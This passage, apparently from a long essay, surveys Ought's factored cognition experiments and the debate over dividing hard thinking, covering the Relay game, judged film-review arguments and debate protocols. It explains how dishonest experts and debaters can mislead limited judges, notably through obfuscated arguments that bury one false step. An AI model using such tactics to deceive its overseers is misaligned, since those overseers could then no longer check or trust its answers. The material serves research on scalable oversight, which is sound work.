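Each of the 281 attempts was a single turn rather than a try at a whole problem, since 281 ten-minute turns come to just under 47 hours. The 40 problems got an average of about seven turns each, or 70 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans thought one of their players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, and they had expected the relay to be substantially slower. Fifteen of the problems got at most four turns. Many of the 36 failures may therefore have happened only because the work stopped too soon.

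The players also made progress on some problems they didn't solve. After 13 attempts at one called A Scoop of Blancmange, their answer was wrong by 0.00000001, so the problem counted as unsolved. Seven people made good progress on another, Empty Chairs, without finishing it.

### What the next player inherited

Players spent much of their time catching up on what others had done. One player later recalled opening some problems to find ten pages of notes on everything that others had tried, with no clear next step. Sometimes the player spent the full ten minutes reading and left without adding anything. Even with good notes, each new person had to work out what the problem was and where the solution stood, which a programmer working alone does only once.

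The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of one line of code. The problem, Pandigital Step Numbers, was to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose neighbouring digits always differ by one, like 9876543210. The players' program used a row of true-or-false marks to record which digits had appeared in a number so far, and the faulty line marked the first digit as missing. The program would therefore count a number only if its first digit appeared again later, so it would miss 9876543210. The line was still there when the last player finished. By then, the players had worked on the relay for at most seven hours in total, about a seventh of the work in the whole experiment.

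The players could learn from Project Euler that their answer was wrong, but not where the mistake was. To find it, they had to understand both the problem and the code, which by then was long and complicated. A small test would have helped, because only one ten-digit number qualifies, 9876543210, and the faulty program would have found none. Ought listed tests for parts of a problem among the strategies that seemed useful.

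In the successful relays on Prize Strings, by contrast, three players built quickly on one another's work and reached the right answer. The problem is to count the 30-day attendance records that would earn a school prize, if a pupil may be late at most once and never absent three days in a row. To extend the count by a day, a program needs to track only whether the pupil has been late yet and how many days in a row they have just missed. That makes six cases, few enough for a newcomer to grasp in a couple of minutes.

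Players did best when someone had left them a piece that made sense by itself. The player who had come across the ten-page documents also remembered a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Anyone who could program could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

A player often helped the group more by tidying the notes, restating the problem simply and listing what to do next than by trying to get as far as possible in ten minutes. This went against players' natural inclination, and they generally needed several turns to learn it. But the 98 players took only 281 turns in total, an average of fewer than three each. Because a smaller group did much of the work, many players must have had even fewer.

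Some groups worked out their own methods, such as using square brackets and crossed-out text to show newcomers which notes they could skip. A reader of the 2020 account suggested reserving some turns entirely for organising information, and a former player replied that people had written the same idea in at least one of the shared documents. Goldhaber would have liked software that let one player hide everything the next didn't need. He also came to think that whoever creates a subtask should first decide what kind of answer it must return, because this makes the task clearer for the person who gets it.

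### How much a failed relay proves

Goldhaber said afterwards that Relay had not been particularly informative about factored cognition. The groups had found the problems hard, and he couldn't tell whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software. If the groups had found them easy, Ought might have held competitions between teams to find the best strategies. He and Evans concluded only that inexperienced players are probably less efficient in a relay than alone, and they were tentative because they had not compared the two rigorously.

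Such a comparison would have required the same people to solve similar problems alone. Skill at Project Euler varied widely among the volunteers, and some could not have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. When a relay of such players failed, the cause may have been unrelated to the ten-minute turns. Players might also have done much better with practice, as they do in most games.

Relay also differed from the tree of questions in Ought's theory. Unlike a helper in a tree, a Relay player could see the original problem and all the notes, so players could notice how the parts fitted together but had far more to read. They worked one after another on the same code, so a bad line affected everyone who came later, whereas a wrong answer in a tree affects only the questions above it. Relay is therefore weak evidence about trees in either direction, though critics later cited it as evidence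 that hard thinking can't be divided.

The Mosaic sessions did use trees, so they are better evidence about the method, but the evidence is limited because they had few participants and lasted only an hour each. They showed that the overhead is large even on questions a good school-leaver can answer in minutes. This mattered less to Ought than it would to a company selling answers, because Ought intended a trained model to eventually take over the small steps.

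Ought described both sets of experiments as exploratory, meant to improve its methods before it gathered serious evidence. When the reader with the crowd estimate proposed a much larger system, Ought answered that it's easy to do busywork that reveals nothing about the question, and that scaling up would have been a mistake while the set-up was still changing from week to week. The biggest of those changes came in 2019, when the lab switched from dividing up the work of producing answers to dividing up the work of judging them.

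## 2019 to 2020: judges who see only one step of an argument

In March 2019, Ought switched from factored generation, its name for splitting up the work of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, which splits up the work of judging one. In the old kind of experiment, a participant might list the nouns in a sentence. In the new kind, they would see two suggested answers, "dog" and "cat", and choose the better one. If the choice was too hard in one step, they could split it up.

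Ought gave four reasons for the change. If experts can already answer a question well, there is little point in rebuilding their ability out of small tasks. The same is true if a machine-learning system trained end to end can answer it, as long as somebody can evaluate the system's answers. Evaluating an answer is also often easier than producing one, as when people who can't solve a Sudoku check a finished one.

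Another reason was the size of the trees. Any interesting task had needed an enormous tree, and Ought had already used well-informed oracles in place of whole branches. It made sense to spend the effort this saved on the branches where splitting the task was most likely to fail, and to reward an opponent for finding them. An experiment with oracles and such an opponent is already close to factored evaluation.

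The last reason was that a judge's choices can be used as a reward in training. A record of people splitting up a task gives a model examples of good work, but it doesn't rank the imperfect attempts the model will make if it can't copy the record exactly. A judge can rank those attempts by picking the better of two answers. Stuhlmüller described the switch as a move from iterated amplification with imitation to iterated amplification with rewards.

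Factored evaluation was a retreat from Ought's second bet, that supervising steps is safer than supervising results. People split up the checking, but nobody supervises how the expert thinks, so a model trained this way may reach its answers by any method that persuades the judges. The Sudoku comparison is also a little too favorable, because anyone can apply the rules of Sudoku to a finished grid, while someone choosing between two recommendations about eye surgery has no such rules to apply.

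### A judge with 650 characters

To test the idea, Ought needed experts who knew much more than the judge, so it let only the experts read the whole text. In the version Ought described in October 2019, the judge might have to decide what a Pitchfork reviewer thinks of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters (about 110 words), and so never sees the whole review. Two experts who can read all of it each offer an answer. One is honest, and the other tries to get the judge to accept a plausible wrong answer. The judge doesn't know which is which and may ask up to six questions before deciding.

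The malicious expert can lie in answer to those questions too. Each question therefore starts a new game, in which another judge chooses between two answers to it under the same rules. The first judge then uses the answer the second judge chose. For the process to end, some judge must choose without asking a question. Quotations are the only thing a judge can always trust, because neither expert may misquote the text or misstate where a quotation comes from.

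Stuhlmüller worked through an example at EA Global, using a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of wood pulp and ice. Two experts disagree about whether the plan could have worked. One says the approach had fundamental problems, and the other says it could have worked if military commanders hadn't opposed it. Both answers sound plausible to someone who hasn't read the article.

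The judge asks for the best argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of the same material. Another judge has to decide how strong that argument is, given one answer that calls it strong and another that says some claims refute it. This judge asks whether those claims would refute the argument if they were true, and then whether they are true. At the lowest level, a judge has to decide whether the programme's makers doubted that the material would work at full scale. One expert quotes a passage about the material being bulletproof. The other quotes a passage saying that the makers built a small boat but doubted anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way, which clearly answers the question.

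The bottom of this tree is easy to judge because a quotation settles it, and the example works because the article happens to contain a sentence on exactly that point. Further up, a judge has to decide how much a small boat proves about an aircraft carrier, which a quotation can't settle. Stuhlmüller wanted to move on to harder cases, with experts who had read a whole book or knew physics, and eventually to subjective questions like the one about eye surgery.

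The incentives also matched the theory only roughly. The malicious expert's reward depended on fooling the judge, but when an audience member asked whether the honest expert was rewarded too, Stuhlmüller said that for now Ought relied on participants "just doing the right thing". He said the design had taken the lab about six months, and he hoped for "relatively conclusive evidence" within about a year, at least for limited sets of questions. By October, Ought had more than 60 participants working a total of over 150 hours a week, which was more than the hours from all its 2018 Mosaic and Relay sessions combined.

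### Two months without a verdict

Despite this work, Ought couldn't show that the honest expert reliably won. It had expected players to discover good strategies themselves, given clear rules and feedback, but many of the tactics they invented were specific to the rules of the game and the conventions of Pitchfork reviews. Ought's own staff found it hard to do better. They concluded that solving the problem would require a few people with some training in probability and logic to focus on it, rather than occasional players.

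Ought thought four of the strategies were worth developing, though none was good enough alone:

- Erol Can Akbaba split each answer into separate claims and had the experts give evidence for every one.
- Liam Donovan had the experts put probabilities on which answer was better, and say which parts of each were likely to mislead.
- Paul Christiano and William Saunders always asked the experts what procedure the judge should use to choose, and then followed it.
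- Saunders and Mati Roy, in two similar versions, had the experts write out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a fixed format, for judges to check.

The third is the most general, since it would work unchanged on eye surgery. But it moves the whole difficulty into one question, because the malicious expert can propose a bad procedure and a judge has to notice that it is bad. The fourth removes the conversation. Once the experts have written everything down, the judges only need to check it, and different judges can check different parts at the same time.

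Judges also made ordinary mistakes. Misreading a question could lead a judge to let the malicious expert win, however weak that expert's answer was. Ought addressed this by giving the same task to several people and letting them vote, which helps with random mistakes but not with a text that misleads everybody.

The size of the trees was another problem, although the switch to evaluation was meant to help with it. If every judge asks all six questions, two levels produce 6 + 36 = 42 subquestions and three levels produce 258. One tree in Ought's game ran for over two months and reached 42 subquestions. By then, 22 participants had completed 195 assignments on it, and nobody had chosen an answer to the top question. Ought called this an extreme case, but Ought can't learn whether a strategy works if the tree never finishes.

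It responded with a version called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path down the tree, and each accepts the other's answers on all the other branches. In a tree with three full levels, that leaves three subquestions to settle instead of 258. This works for the honest expert if the wrong answer depends on one identifiable falsehood, since the path can lead to it. It works less well when an answer is wrong because of many small distortions, none of which matters much alone. Arguments with similarly hidden flaws came up in later experiments on debate.

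### Film reviews in pieces

Ought changed the design again for its last experiment of this kind, dropping the live questions. It published the results on 11 January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert who worked for Ought read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. Either way, they then built an argument for the claim, which Ought called a claim tree.

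At depth 0, the tree is only the claim. At depth 1, the expert adds short quotations from the review that support it. At depth 2, the expert supports the main claim with subclaims and supports the subclaims with quotations. Another expert, who has also read the review, adds rebuttals at each step. The rebuttals can only be quotations, chosen to show, for example, that the first expert took a line out of context.

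Each judge saw only one step of a tree, so no judge saw the whole of a depth-2 argument. Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Judges answered with a number from 0% to 100% and wrote a short explanation. By contrast, in debate, a related scheme that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, a judge usually reads the whole exchange before choosing a winner.

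At least four people judged every step, so Ought needed a rule for turning their numbers into a verdict. The rule has two settings, a percentile p and a threshold t. For each step s, let Q(s) be the p-th percentile of its judgments. The rule then accepts the claim if

min Q(s) > t

where the minimum runs over all the steps in the tree. Ought called this "weakest-link" semantics, because one bad step is enough to sink the claim. A low percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. If four judges answer 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, three-quarters of the way from the lowest number to the next.

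### One tree, two verdicts

Take the claim about gender relations and suppose that it is true. The subclaims and all the numbers below are invented.

| Step | Four judgments | 25th percentile | 1st percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three subclaims support the main claim | 60, 70, 80, 90 | 67.5 | 60.3 |
| Quotations show that the heroine makes the important decisions | 55, 75, 85, 95 | 70.0 | 55.6 |
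| Quotations show that the film mocks her husband's views | 30, 50, 70, 80 | 45.0 | 30.6 |
| Quotations show that the reviewer finds the ending liberating | 65, 70, 90, 95 | 68.8 | 65.2 |

With the percentile at 25 and the threshold at 50%, three steps pass, but the step about the husband gets 45% and fails, so the rule rejects a true claim. With the percentile at 1 and the threshold at 23%, the weakest step gets 30.6%, and the rule accepts the claim. If the most sceptical judge of that step had said 20% instead of 30%, the 1st percentile would have fallen to 20.9%, and the claim would have failed under both settings because of one person out of 16.

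Ought tried both of these settings on its real data.

### What the judges could tell

The experts built trees for 51 reviews. Ought had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. Judges made 2,722 judgments: 826 at depth 0, 344 at depth 1 and 1,552 at depth 2, where trees averaged 4.2 steps.

The bare claims tested whether participants could guess the answer from general knowledge of films, and they could not. The median judgment was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when participants had to choose true or false, they got 20 of the 51 claims right.

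Ought cared most about not accepting false claims, so at each depth it looked for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. Recall in the table is the share of true claims that the rule accepted. The columns for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile and threshold | 72 and 59% | 30 and 69% | 1 and 23% |
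| True claims accepted (true positives) | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| True claims rejected (false negatives) | 23 | 16 | 14 |
| False claims accepted (false positives) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| False claims rejected (true negatives) | 26 | 24 | 24 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

At depth 2, the rule accepted 11 claims, and 10 of them were true, although no judge had read the review or seen the whole argument. That is an achievement, if it holds up. The rule was much less useful for telling true claims from false ones, because it also rejected more than half of the true claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

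The result is doubtful because Ought chose the settings after seeing the data. It had picked a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but dropped it because the set-up had changed too much since then. If the settings had been fixed in advance, chance alone would produce ten or more true claims among 11 accepted ones in fewer than one in 500 experiments. But Ought could choose from thousands of combinations of settings, and most of them did worse. At the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%, precision was 0.60 and accuracy 0.59. At the median with a threshold of 75%, precision was 0.60 and accuracy 0.55.

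Depth 0 gives a rough idea of how much tuning alone could have achieved. Ought tuned the rule there too, on judgments little better than guesses, and the best settings accepted only two claims. So tuning probably doesn't explain the whole result at depth 2. Testing on a new set of reviews, with the settings fixed beforehand, would have shown how much it does explain.

The winning settings are also odd. The 1st percentile of seven or eight judgments is practically the lowest one, so any judge could veto a claim with a rating below about 23%. An average depth-2 tree collected 32 judgments, and nearly all of them had to be above that threshold for a true claim to be accepted. The number of judges also varied from step to step, and a step with ten judges is more likely to include a harsh one than a step with four, however good its evidence is.

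Ought had hoped that combining several judgments would smooth out occasional errors, but the judges disagreed far more than it expected. Two people looking at the same few lines could come to opposite conclusions. They also tended to believe what they read, and their average judgment was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had made the claim up. The lowest judgments were so informative because an average would have let more false claims through. Ought also looked at the 25th percentile of judgments for each tree's weakest step. It was below 25% in only one tree for a true claim and in nine of the 25 trees for false claims, so the judges found some bad steps, but most false arguments had no step that looked so weak to them.

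Ought couldn't show a significant difference between depths 1 and 2, the most important comparison for factored cognition. A depth-1 tree has only one step, so every judge sees the entire argument and nothing is divided. The improvement over depth 0 therefore shows only that people judge a claim better when they have some evidence. Division starts at depth 2, where judges classified 34 of 49 trees correctly, against 33 of 51 at depth 1. The depth-2 judges who weighed the subclaims also had more to read, up to 600 characters including the rebuttals, while depth-1 judges saw at most 400. Ought didn't report how well people judged when they saw a whole depth-2 tree at once, which would have measured how much accuracy was lost by splitting the argument.

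The claims were also not typical. The expert who wrote a claim also built its tree, knew what the experiment was for, and had instructions to choose claims that suited a depth-2 argument. All the claims stayed close to the text. Ought didn't believe its results applied to a broad set of claims, though it pointed out that such mixed results hardly suggest it had happened to pick convenient claims. Many participants also judged several steps of the same tree. Ought tried to avoid this through scheduling, and excluded people who said they had recognised the argument.

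### Kids and brats

Ought reviewed each wrong verdict, using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. One of the nine false claims that had been accepted was, in simplified form, that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". A judge who sees only these quotations will probably picture teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties.

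The whole review makes this clear, but no single line of it does. It mentions, for instance, that one of the group is a college graduate, and other details elsewhere point the same way. The second expert had 200 characters of quotation for a rebuttal, from a text that might run to 5,000, and couldn't fit the scattered details in. If S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text, Ought described such cases as

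P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

The quotation is accurate and the judge reasons sensibly from it, but makes a mistake only because the rest of the review is hidden. More judges wouldn't help, since they would all see the same two lines. In some cases, a 300-character quotation would have given enough context, but in others the context was spread through the whole review.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world although China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually glad about the film's artistic take on history. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. Judges missed that none of these subclaims established that the politics was what the reviewer was glad about. The other expert could not point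 out the gap, because a rebuttal had to be a quotation and the review contains no sentence about what the argument left out. Overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine false positives.

The same limits also led judges to reject some true claims. One review spends a paragraph on what a woman named Ruth puts up with, including a truck belching smoke in traffic and a stranger in a bar who spoils the plot of her new book. Ought judged the paragraph as a whole to be positive about the film, though no single sentence in it says much about the film's quality. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the 12 false negatives, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight.

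Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own supporting quotations. Someone could then have answered the high-school claim by writing that the activists are adults and quoting several lines from different parts of the review. The change would probably have dealt with that claim and with the missing link in the one about China. But these rebuttals would also need judging, and might need rebuttals of their own, which would make the trees larger again. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5 and to evaluate claims about whole collections of books. If every claim above the bottom layer rested on three subclaims, a depth-5 tree would have 121 steps, and under the weakest-link rule a true claim would have to pass all of them.

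### No sequel

The January report lists many improvements for future experiments, from fixing the settings in advance to starting with simpler arguments about arithmetic. *Updates*, Ought's list of its own posts, has no later report on human judges. In a post later that year, Ought wrote that it had finished its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and had since built Elicit, which was then a tool for forecasters. Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) still describes factored cognition, factored evaluation and debate as "yet unproven approaches".

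Evans (2020) announced the film-review results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The post drew one comment, around 2023, from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI alignment. He asked whether this had been the final update, since the experiments "do not seem very conclusive" and the promised further ones had never appeared. He also asked what had happened and what it implied for alignment schemes of this type. Nobody had replied by September 2025.

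Stuhlmüller had called Elicit the "natural continuation" of the work with human participants, now that language models could do the small tasks. In August 2022, when Ought took questions on the EA Forum, someone asked why it was building a product instead of doing alignment research directly. A team member replied that in the early experiments, choosing the right task had felt about as hard as choosing the right mechanism. The team had to decide whether people should divide up their reasoning about essays, SAT questions, film reviews or forecasts. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether factored cognition had failed or whether a simpler task would have tested it better. Their findings seemed brittle, and they doubted that these would carry over to a system in real use.

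## 2018 to 2022: the dispute over whether hard thinking can be divided

Other researchers had been arguing since 2018, mostly without data, about whether hard thinking can be divided. The sceptics thought the answer was already fairly clear, some because of how people learn mathematics and others because of what they had seen at work.

### One day to learn calculus

In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to iterated amplification, and Christiano inserted replies between the paragraphs. Yudkowsky imagined clever helpers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can understand algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

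Hessian-free optimisation is a method for training neural networks that uses a network's Hessian without ever writing it all out. The Hessian is a table showing how the effect of changing each parameter depends on every other parameter, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Yudkowsky knew that the method had gone out of fashion, but chose it because no everyday comparison captures it. Anyone can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he could think of no picture that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. He thought someone without calculus would be very unlikely to come up with such a picture.

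He ruled out in advance an answer in which the helpers carry out a computer program one step at a time, much as Elkins's small pages could later evaluate any lambda term, and the program does the inventing. All the intelligence would then be in the program, and the helpers would contribute no more than a dog trained to operate the machine. They would also have no influence over what the system did, because people's good intentions affect only things they understand. Helpers who don't understand the optimisation can't tell whether the system is using it for good or evil.

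Christiano replied that he had never assumed a system of aligned parts must itself be aligned. He thought systems go wrong when something inside them optimises for the wrong thing. He planned to start with weak helpers that don't do this and to combine them without introducing such optimisation. He called his dispute with Yudkowsky over whether a group could become more capable in this way "a disagreement about the decomposability of cognitive work". He wanted to settle it by experiment, on simple tasks where the two expected different results.

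In the comments, he responded about calculus by arguing that if people can write a piece of knowledge down formally, they can also spread it over many pages. Intuition lets a mathematician quickly reach a conclusion that would take longer using formal rules, but the tree's slowness isn't a serious problem because the model trained on its answers will be fast. Nobody needs to hold a whole theory in mind either, since one helper can handle assumption A and another assumption B, while a third reasons about whatever satisfies both.

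This explains how a group could use calculus better than it explains how a group could invent it. A helper can apply the rule for differentiating x² on a single page, but only if somebody has already seen that such rules are worth having. For problems that need a creative insight, Christiano suggested a search in which many helpers propose ideas and others judge them. If one helper in 100,000 would find the right idea in a day, a million helpers would produce about ten good proposals, which the judges would have to pick out from 999,990 others. Christiano warned that a search that large may also turn up a proposal that fools the judges. The search is safe only if a group can judge proposals very reliably, and Ought's film-review judges were far less reliable than that.

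### A week or ten minutes

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one reader doubted that a tree of helpers could safely do a year's worth of research, for example on how to copy a human brain into a computer. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really couldn't match one scientist working for a year. The reader conceded that they probably could, because a newcomer might need only a day or two to catch up. But the reader thought that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week, even with about 40,000 times as many working hours.

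A person might also spend the whole turn catching up, however long it is. Another reader imagined a scientist who spends a week absorbing what others have found and then disappears without adding anything. Some Relay players later spent their ten minutes this way. Christiano answered that a tree can spread what it knows over many people without passing all of it to each one, and he asked for examples of knowledge that couldn't be spread this way. He already had one, which he credited to Wei Dai. Someone who has acquired a skill through long practice may be able to use it only by looking at the whole problem, and can't write the skill down for others. Christiano thought the tree could do without such skills if it could learn them again from data.

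In January 2021, a writer on LessWrong turned the worry about short turns into a formula. Suppose people ask better questions as they come to understand a problem, so that each answer increases their understanding by a fraction c. If they start with an understanding of 1, then after t answers they have

f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ

If a helper has time for 20 subquestions and each answer increases their understanding by 10% (these numbers are invented), their understanding grows by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. Someone who thinks alone for years has no team to answer their questions and might gain only 0.01% from each. That person needs about 19,000 questions to match the helper, but can then continue, while the helper has run out of time. The helper could ask someone else which question to ask next, but the writer thought this wouldn't help much, because finding the best question may be about as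 hard as solving the problem.

Nobody has measured whether understanding grows like this, but the writer also made a testable prediction. The writer was 85% confident that Ought would not get people to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook on an unfamiliar subject if each person had at most 30 minutes. This task is close to the hard case Stuhlmüller had described in 2018. Ought had already ended its experiments on people when the writer made the prediction.

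In 2018 Christiano also forecast that people could probably learn to split up tasks like Yudkowsky's, and he expected good demonstrations within one to two years. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he replied that work on easier questions, about physics, was making reasonable progress but was "much slower than I had hoped".

### The factor nobody can find

Some of that work used debate. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a version in which two people argue for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge who knows less physics. Each debater supports their answer with answers to subquestions. They then choose one point of disagreement and argue about that in the same way, repeating the process until the judge can decide. The debate follows a single branch of what could be an enormous tree of subquestions, as in Ought's Most Interesting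 Branch.

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop them. For example, debaters made vague statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let an opponent pin down the meaning through cross-examination. But they found no rule that stopped what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing a fatal mistake that neither debater knows how to locate.

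Suppose a debater claims that 1,025,683 is a prime number. If it weren't, it would have a factor between 2 and 1,012. The debater therefore offers 1,024 steps: 2 doesn't divide it, 3 doesn't divide it, and so on up to 1,025. Every step is true except the one for 619, because 619 × 1,657 = 1,025,683.

The honest debater knows the claim is false from a test that doesn't involve looking for factors. If p is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1. For 1,025,683 the remainder is different, so the number can't be prime, but the test doesn't indicate what its factors are. To win the debate, the honest debater must say whether the mistake lies between 2 and 513 or between 514 and 1,025, then keep choosing half of the remaining range, making ten choices in all. A debater who has to guess each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the mistake.

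The judge can't easily find the flawed step either. Checking 20 steps at random gives a 2% chance of hitting the one for 619, and a 90% chance requires 922 checks. If the debater had instead chosen a number of similar size that really is prime, the argument would look the same, and a dishonest opponent could insist that one of the steps was probably wrong without saying which. If the judge starts out thinking that the two cases are equally likely and finds nothing wrong in 20 steps, the flawed case still has a probability of 49.5%.

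A computer can do 1,024 divisions in an instant, so this trick would fail. Barnes and Christiano used the same idea with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with far too many possible factors to try. They didn't think this example would cause real trouble either, because the honest debater could explain that it is much easier to show that a number has factors than to find them. That would give a judge a reason to distrust the long argument.

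Their physics problems, about things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, offered no such explanation. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer, then defend both points in the same way. After many rounds, they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

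Formal logic gives an exact version. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A with an even chance of being true and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false because F is false. If A is false, the second counts as true because its condition isn't met. Repeating the move on each assertion gives four assertions, one of which is false, and ten rounds give 1,024.

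Honest arguments in physics can also be long and depend on many steps. Barnes and Christiano expanded two examples less than halfway, and each argument already had about 30 parts. The debaters' largest disagreement at the ends of the branches was between roughly 100% and 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which is difficult for a layperson.

These examples show that such arguments are possible, but not how often they would work against a competent opponent. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The problem is still serious for Ought's first bet because it doesn't depend on anyone being confused or short of time. The judges in the film-review experiment missed mistakes in steps they were shown, whereas here even a group of perfect judges would have to check nearly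 every step.

The same thing can happen in iterated amplification, even though it has no dishonest debater. The person at the top may split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer. Without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions, nobody can reliably tell the resulting wrong answer from a right one that came from a good split.

Earlier theoretical work had shown that a judge with limited time could supervise debates about problems in PSPACE, a class that includes working out perfect play in many games. Cross-examination extended this result to arguments too long for anyone to write down. But the proofs assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people could trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. Roughly, these are conclusions for which a debater can write out the whole argument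 and a checker can go through it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that writing out the whole argument is often impossible. An AI system may reach an answer through a fairly short computation, while a version that people can follow is much longer. If the length of the human version grows with the cube of the AI's, for instance, 10,000 steps become a trillion. The debaters can then explore only a small part of the argument, which makes obfuscated arguments a problem.

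### Rating the steps instead

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator only says how likely each one is to be true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

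In the prime-number example, an estimator who doesn't know where the factor is can give every step a 1,023/1,024 probability of being true. Together, those ratings allow for one false step, so the prover hasn't established that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that particular ratings are wrong, but the prover doesn't know where the factor is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning roughly that its conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the subclaims. The 1,024-step argument isn't stable, even when the number is prime. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 1 to 1,023/1,024 and treats the steps as independent, the probability that they are all true falls from 100% to about 37%. The honest prover knows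 the estimator's probabilities are too low, but each is so nearly right that checking a few steps would hardly reveal the error.

When an argument isn't stable, the protocol still doesn't reward a dishonest prover, but an honest one may be unable to get a true conclusion accepted. Nobody knows how many of the arguments people care about are stable. One reader admired the mathematics but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split up tasks. The proof shows only that a good strategy for the honest side exists, and training might not find it.

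### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at several technology start-ups, made a much less technical case against HCH in 2022. He warned that these were uncharitable intuitions and that his considered opinions were usually kinder. He saw HCH as an infinite bureaucracy, and thought anyone who had worked at a company with more than a dozen people would know that humans are bad at splitting up cognitive work.

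Wentworth argued that the good intentions of HCH's helpers would not set them apart from real bureaucrats, most of whom are also trying to help. He blamed bureaucracies' problems on a shortage of coordination and of good interfaces, meaning ways for people who know different things to work together without each having to learn what the other knows. His example was a business owner who needs a contract but doesn't know the law, working with a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expected an owner who was also a legal expert to write a much better contract than the pair. He had seen the same problem with product designers and programmers, and pointed out that firms still lack a general solution even though they would gain a great deal from one.

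Wentworth also cited Relay. He thought the turns had lasted about five minutes but wasn't sure; Ought reported ten. A participant had told him that the shared notes were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Wentworth thought this account basically matched Ought's write-up. It matches the complaints about long notes, but not the successful relays on Prize Strings.

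Wentworth said he had expected the failure all along. But he recalled first hearing about Ought's experiment in the summer of 2019, before it was run, whereas Ought had published Relay's results in December 2018. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who was more hopeful about dividing work, wrote down his predictions before anyone had played. He thought ten-minute turns seemed nearly hopeless for one of the harder problems, and predicted that it would take more than 50 times as long as solving it alone, or over 1,500 turns. For a 45-minute problem, he thought it plausible that the fifth player would ignore the notes, find the solution and leave later players to program it. Since a sceptic and a relative optimist both expected Relay to go badly, its failure gives little reason to prefer one view over the other.

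Evidence from companies is also inconclusive. One reader objected that groups obviously achieve things individuals can't, and that companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator tend to have more employees if they sell for more. Wentworth answered that success leads companies to hire, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars. A hundred people also put in a hundred times as many hours as one person, but factored cognition depends on whether they can succeed without anyone doing a large part of the thinking alone. Another reader guessed from experience on programming projects that output grows with the square root of team size, so that 100 people achieve as much as ten would if they lost nothing by working together. If so, dividing work is wasteful but still worthwhile for someone with plenty of cheap helpers.

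Wentworth accepted that some work divides well, as in assembly lines and competitive markets. But he argued more generally that anyone who relies on division to solve alignment has to divide every subproblem, and that a single one people can't split without missing something crucial would ruin the result. This is a strong argument against depending on factored cognition for everything, but a much weaker one against using it in a research assistant, where a question that divides badly leads to one bad answer. A system could also give an indivisible subproblem to one capable model with all of the context, though the supervisor then couldn't see the steps where they matter most.

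### Copies of one person

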